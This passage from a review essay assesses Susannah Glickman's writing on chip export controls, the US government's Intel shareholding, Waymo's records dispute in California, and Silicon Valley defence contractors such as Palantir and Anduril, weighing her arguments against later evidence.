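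The gap in quantity remains very large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, so the gap between the countries could be larger or smaller. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Glickman underestimated Chinese engineers, but she was right that China would struggle to match the leaders.

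She was less right about the reason. She thought the October 2022 export controls were possibly "more rhetoric than substance" and stressed the cost of making leading-edge chips and China's economic troubles. But Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

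Chips still get past the controls, as Glickman expected. She and Dutta noted in 2025 that TSMC had failed to keep its chips from Chinese users. Some of those chips ended up in Huawei's AI processors, which made China's own factories look more capable than they were.

Glickman and Dutta's main short-term worry was that new fabs would produce more chips than anyone needed and prices would collapse. They suggested a strategic reserve to absorb the surplus. Bown and Wang had also raised the possibility of overcapacity.

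Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of available memory chip capacity. IDC expected average smartphone prices to rise about 29 per cent in 2026. Intel misjudged demand. According to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, it cancelled chip factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

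The forecast was wrong for 2026, but it could still come true. Many subsidised fabs have not opened, and chipmakers have often built too much during a boom. If spending on AI falls as the Ohio plant and others start up, the surplus could arrive around 2030.

### A public fab or a public shareholding

Glickman's proposal for a nationally owned chip factory takes up only the last paragraph of the 2023 essay. The government would run the factory and sell chips to civilian customers, so that the factory had enough volume to find and fix manufacturing errors. It would be a steady supplier and reduce the need to subsidise private firms. She also thought it would ease tensions with China, because the United States would depend less on Taiwan. That last benefit is doubtful, because China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and if the United States needed the island less, it might also be less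 willing to defend it.

Glickman does not give a budget or say where the fab would get its manufacturing process. Getting the process is the harder problem, because a new fab starts with no experience of its own. Goldberg and colleagues find that newcomers learn a good deal from foreign producers' experience, but only if those producers are willing to share what they know. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have little reason to help a state-owned competitor. Japan is now backing Rapidus, a new company trying to make advanced chips with help from IBM. If Rapidus succeeds, Glickman's idea will look much more practical.

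The best historical argument for her proposal, which she does not use, is that TSMC itself grew out of a public factory. In the 1970s Taiwan's government set up a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA and took on all the risk. It later turned the work over to new companies, including TSMC, and contributed $100 million to TSMC's first foundry. A state can therefore start a successful chipmaker, but Taiwan had a willing foreign partner, and a leading-edge fab now costs about two hundred times that contribution.

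Goldberg and colleagues partly support her on subsidies in general. They find that government help was vital to the industry's growth, especially in its early years, but that some of the benefit goes to foreign producers. They also find that learning alone does not justify a subsidy if the firm that learns already gets the full reward. The danger of relying on a few factories in one region is a better reason to subsidize. Their simulations of countries competing with subsidies are unfinished, so the study cannot show whether the CHIPS Act was worth its cost.

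The government instead became a shareholder. In August 2025 Intel announced that the United States would take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion was from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

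On the Lawfare podcast *The Defense Tech Paradox, with Susannah Glickman* (Manes, Glickman and Patja, 2025), Glickman said that the Intel deal and similar ones looked "a lot like private equity". As she describes them, private equity firms take over a company, load it with debt, make cuts so that the accounts look better, and then sell it. The comparison is weak on the finances, because the Intel deal involved no takeover and no new debt. It is stronger on how the government made the deal, since officials in 2025 bargained with one company at a time, whereas the CHIPS Act set out to revive a whole sector. Glickman feared that such deals would become a patronage network and a way around Congress.

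Court documents have since given her some support. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, summarises a WIRED report on a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's board and the Commerce Department. According to Intel's notes, a department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the terms offered were not attractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

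The government pressed Intel hard for shares but gave up some of its power to make the company build. It dropped its rights to reclaim any of the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the resulting profits, and a week later Intel disclosed that the construction milestones had also been removed. Glickman and Dutta had argued in 2025, following the sociologist Vivek Chibber, that industrial policy works only if the state can discipline the companies it pays, and by that standard the deal was a step backwards.

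The government's Intel stake has done well as an investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is well over twice what the government put in, and ordinary grants would have left it with no shares. But as a passive shareholder, the government cannot order Intel to finish the plant in Ohio, whereas a public fab would have let it decide what to build and when.

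## Technology companies and state power: Gulf investors, Waymo and defence contractors

The state acquired a share in Intel, but much of Glickman's other magazine writing is about the influence of companies and investors on the state. She wrote two short articles for The American Prospect, on Gulf money and driverless taxis, and then a long essay for the New York Review of Books on the technology firms that sell to the military.

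### Gulf money and driverless taxis

The earliest of these, "The Gulf States' Tech Play", came out in March 2022. The American Prospect summarises it as showing how Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates use "prodigious investments in technology firms as a political weapon". The motive is plausible, since MERIP's *The Financial Ties That Bind the Arab Gulf Monarchies* (2022) argues that both sides have long expected such investments to serve geopolitical as well as economic ends. It is less clear whether the strategy works. According to Phenomenal World (2026), years of Gulf investment in Silicon Valley brought little technology to the Gulf. In 2025, however, Saudi Arabia pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 units of Nvidia's most advanced AI hardware. But Washington controlled the chips, so it had leverage too. The investments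 may also simply be good business. Fortune (2026) reports that Gulf funds, which analysts once criticised for backing SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund and its stake in WeWork, now stand to make billions from AI.

In "Corporate Capture in California" (September 2023), Glickman describes how California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) handled a request for the permit application filed by Waymo, Google's sister company. The DMV invited Waymo to black out trade secrets, and Waymo blacked out even some of the DMV's own questions. The department then invited Waymo to sue it to stop the release, as 404 Media also reports. The DMV took no side in the lawsuit, and the person who had requested the records filed no evidence. The judge therefore heard only Waymo's case, and ruled that material including crash data could stay secret. The DMV told Glickman that state law gives companies the right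 to go to court. The law does give them that right, but this does not explain why a public agency would not argue for disclosing safety records.

Glickman calls this capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. California has since restricted driverless car companies, which fits that description poorly. A month after the article, the DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. In July 2026 Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that another state agency's delay was holding up Waymo's expansion, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. But the DMV suspended Cruise only after someone had been badly hurt, which fits Glickman's prediction that regulators would step in only once the harm was obvious. Her case for opening the records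 holds even if the cars are safer than human drivers, because outsiders need the data to check that.

### Military Keynesianism

The New York Review essay is about defence tech, the Silicon Valley companies that sell software, drones and AI to the military. Its main examples are Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. They want contracts that now go to the primes, which are large, long-established contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

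In *The War Over Defense Tech* (2025), Glickman argues that American growth and welfare have depended on military spending since the Second World War. Chip and defence firms relied on that spending but attributed their success to their own genius. Defence tech firms now openly call for the state to rebuild industry, yet they back an administration that is dismantling the agencies and research funding needed to do so. Their investors reward short-term gains, so the firms have little reason to care. Glickman concludes that they are endangering the country's productive industries and, eventually, their own profits.

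Military Keynesianism is the use of military spending to drive growth and pay for public goods. Glickman's best evidence comes from the Second World War, which consumed 57 per cent of national income. The federal Defense Plant Corporation built about 30 per cent of the factory capacity that mobilisation depended on, and new plants began to industrialise the South and West. The defence budget is now nearly $1 trillion, and it still pays for housing and health care for military families and for civilian goods from wooden pallets to satellites. Because Congress can direct the money to particular places, members of both parties vote for it. Glickman sees a drawback in that anyone who wants public money for something else has to present it as national security.

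This is convincing for the 1940s to the 1960s but less so for later decades. Defence took about 9 per cent of national output in the late 1960s and takes about 3 per cent now, and Social Security alone costs far more. By Glickman's own figures, military procurement fell 60 per cent between 1989 and 1997, yet the economy boomed in the late 1990s. Military spending still matters a great deal to certain regions and industries, but the economy as a whole no longer depends on it.

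The 1990s cuts also produced today's prime contractors. In 1993 Pentagon officials told defence executives at a dinner, later known as the "last supper", that many of their companies would not survive. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, merged it with Lockheed and took over other firms. The new company closed a quarter of its plants and laid off 100,000 workers, and its share price nearly doubled in two years. Glickman thinks its products got worse, cost more and took longer to arrive.

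Augustine told her he had feared that the government would nationalise parts of the industry. This is only his recollection, and she said in the December 2025 Lawfare interview that a defence scholar active at the time had known nothing of it. Augustine also helped to found In-Q-Tel, the CIA's non-profit venture capital fund, which helped to create Palantir, a competitor to his own company. In-Q-Tel gave Palantir about $2 million in an early funding round, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in July 2026.

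### Sankar's case, and Glickman's answer

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published "The Defense Reformation" in October 2024 as eighteen theses in the manner of Martin Luther. He attached it to his statement to the Senate in January 2025. Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, calls the Pentagon both "a difficult customer" and "the only customer."

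Sankar argues that a sole buyer can dictate detailed requirements and often pays "cost-plus", meaning the supplier's costs plus a profit. The supplier then gains little by being faster or cheaper. Companies with other customers leave, and those that remain face no market that would expose their faults. During the Cold War, Chrysler made cars and missiles, and the cereal company General Mills made artillery. Sankar writes that defence specialists received 6 per cent of defence spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 per cent now, though his chart covers only major weapons programmes. He wants the armed services to compete with one another and companies to risk their own money on research.

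Others in the business describe the danger in similar terms. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) say that weapons arrive late and over budget, and that some key munitions would run out in a week of war with an equal power. Anduril's Christian Brose told the Hoover Institution that the country had built its forces for short wars, with expensive weapons that are hard to replace. They all stand to gain from reform. But in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, the Australian defence analyst Michael Shoebridge (2024) notes Palantir's interest and still largely agrees with the diagnosis. So does Glickman, who accepts that the prime contractors have stifled competition and let costs run out of control.

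Sankar's best example is SpaceX. He credits it with cutting launch costs by 85 per cent and developing a rocket for $400 million that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion. This is strong evidence against cost-plus contracts but poor evidence for doing without the state, since NASA helped pay for the rocket's development and signed a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights before the rocket had flown.

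Glickman's reply is mostly historical. Sankar had said on The Merge, a military podcast, that "founders" such as Jack Northrop and Glenn Martin were behind American strength in the Second World War and the early Cold War. Glickman instead credits a planned economy. The War Production Board even made whiskey distillers devote 60 per cent of their output to industrial alcohol.

Glickman is plainly right about who planned and paid. But Sankar's theses are less one-sided than his podcast remark. His heroes in them include Hyman Rickover, a naval officer who ran the navy's reactor programme for over thirty years, and he acknowledges that the government was the first customer for GPS and semiconductors. Private manufacturers also ran most of the wartime plants. The carmaker Pontiac, for example, became the leading producer of one anti-aircraft gun and greatly reduced the time needed to make it.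 Glickman and Sankar disagree about whether the state does better by planning an industry or by making rivals compete for its orders, and in the war it did both.

### From denying industrial policy to proclaiming it

The Lawfare interview, published by Manes and colleagues, shows the central paradox more clearly than the essay does. The chip firms in Glickman's dissertation insisted that they were not doing industrial policy while lobbying for it in private, whereas defence tech firms say they are reviving industry but, in her view, are destroying the conditions for it. She adds that many companies call themselves defence tech without sharing this political project. In October 2025 she also made the argument on Doug Henwood's programme Behind the News, in the Jacobin Radio episode *Big-Tech War Profiteers*.

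"Reversal" is a good description of the change in rhetoric, but Sankar is an awkward example. He does not use the phrase "industrial policy" in his theses or his Senate statement. He compares the Pentagon's five-year plans to those of the countries America defeated, and he wants the Pentagon to be a better customer. Government purchasing is a form of industrial policy, so Glickman can fairly say he is calling for it. But he never promised to defend federal research or the CHIPS Act, so he does not contradict himself by failing to do so. The charge better fits conservative think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute, which Glickman notes was long hostile to industrial policy but now publishes papers in favour of it when it serves national security.

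Glickman's evidence that the administration is dismantling things is solid. She lists cuts to research, to the Pentagon's civilian staff and to its weapons-testing office, along with an immigration raid on a Hyundai factory in Georgia that humiliated the Korean workers whose skills the country wanted. She found no serious public protest from the defence tech firms. In November 2025 Sankar, in *War Footing*, praised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as "fully sold on the need for action and change". He was responding to a speech about buying weapons, so his praise does not show that he favours the research cuts. Palantir also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, as The Nation (2026) reports that it has an open-ended $1 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security.

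Glickman told Lawfare that some people in the industry think they can replace public research by hiring scientists as needed, much as a state might replace its army with mercenaries. She objected that the most useful research can require decades of steady funding, which companies have little reason to provide.

The administration has also built things, which makes the word "dismantling" less accurate. Glickman says its main spending law gives the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital $200 billion to spend. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It also lent the company $150 million, guaranteed a minimum price and promised to buy its magnets, although the company had begun making them only the year before. Glickman objects here, as with Intel, to making deals with one firm at a time. She told Lawfare that price floors and purchase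 guarantees were interesting ideas that would make more sense for a wider set of companies. This practical proposal would answer much of her worry about favouritism.

Glickman thinks the officials making these deals have misread China as a state that picks companies the way a private equity firm does. She points instead to decades of public investment, fierce competition between provinces and a government willing to discipline business. Sankar could agree with her about competition.

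### What the investors reward

Glickman told Lawfare that venture capitalists began to see defence as a safe bet when interest rates rose and trends such as the metaverse looked risky. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts venture investment in defence technology at about $27 billion in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025.

She argues that such investors care more about growth than about durable weapons, and that war is good for growth. In 2023 a representative of one fund, America's Frontier Fund, told investors that a conflict in the Pacific would multiply the value of some of its holdings tenfold "overnight". The valuations depend on hopes. The Merge reports that Anduril raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, and warns that a contract's ceiling is not the same as the revenue a company books. Sankar's table shows that Palantir, with 3,892 employees, was worth more than any of the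 prime contractors in December 2024. He takes this as a sign of renewal, but it could equally support Glickman's view that investors are paying for imagined future profits.

Two parts of her case are weaker. Palantir was founded in 2003 and did not go public until 2020, so its early backers were hardly looking for a quick return. The profits she calls "nearly guaranteed" are also far from certain. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024) describes how Rebellion Defense reached a $1 billion valuation, failed to win the contract it had staked its future on and collapsed. Private investors bore the whole loss, whereas taxpayers often pay when a prime contractor goes over budget. In Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, worries that if his company is the only success, investors will lose a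 lot of money and stay away for twenty years.

### Do the weapons work?

Glickman's main test case is Ukraine, where American drones proved fragile and Russian jamming defeated many of them. Both she and the Quincy Institute cite Wall Street Journal reporting that most small drones from American start-ups had failed in combat. She also points out that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, dated Ukraine's long-range drone strikes much too early in the war.

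These reports date from 2024 or earlier, and drone designs change within months, so they are weak evidence about what the companies sell in late 2026. One of the makers she names, AeroVironment, was founded in 1971 and is not a venture-backed start-up. The Ukrainians also preferred cheap, mass-produced drones, many of them from competing small local firms. This preference counts against Silicon Valley's products but supports its argument for mass production and competition.

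The evidence from the United States is also mixed. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, promising thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but the first deliveries were in the hundreds. A 2025 Army memo described an Anduril battlefield network as "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what on it. The fault was serious, but the network was a prototype, and the Army tests prototypes to find such faults. Glickman also calls Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse military images, unpromising, but she bases this on a 2011 test of drone cameras, six years before Maven began. Maven is now a permanent programme, and the Pentagon has spread Palantir's version of it throughout the military.

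Maven's success makes another of her warnings, about dependence on one company, more pressing. Palantir's code is closed and the company hosts it, so a customer that builds its work around the software will find it expensive to leave. A former Army officer, Eric Robinson, recalled that in the 2010s Palantir recoded users' data so that they could not export it. Sankar replies that contracts can guarantee continued service, and that customers can avoid lock-in by having several competing suppliers whose systems work together from the start. The Pentagon seems to be doing this with AI models. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed to provide AI for its classified networks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how it could use that company's models shows that a supplier's terms can matter a great deal. For Maven itself, the risk of dependence is real, and permanent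 funding increases it.

The companies praise competition, but they have lobbied for more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many contracting rules and can take a successful prototype into production without another round of bidding. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, these grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, worth $18 billion. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements there were or which had led to production, and congressional auditors found gaps in the data again in September 2025. Without those records, nobody, including Glickman, can show whether the new system delivers better weapons sooner or does worse than the old one.

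Glickman warns that these firms threaten the foundations of the American economy, though their Pentagon funding is still small. Nine leading AI firms had just over $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 per cent of the department's budget, while the five largest prime contractors receive about a third of its contract money. Glickman told Lawfare that if the new firms replace the prime contractors, the Pentagon could end up with a different set of monopolies.
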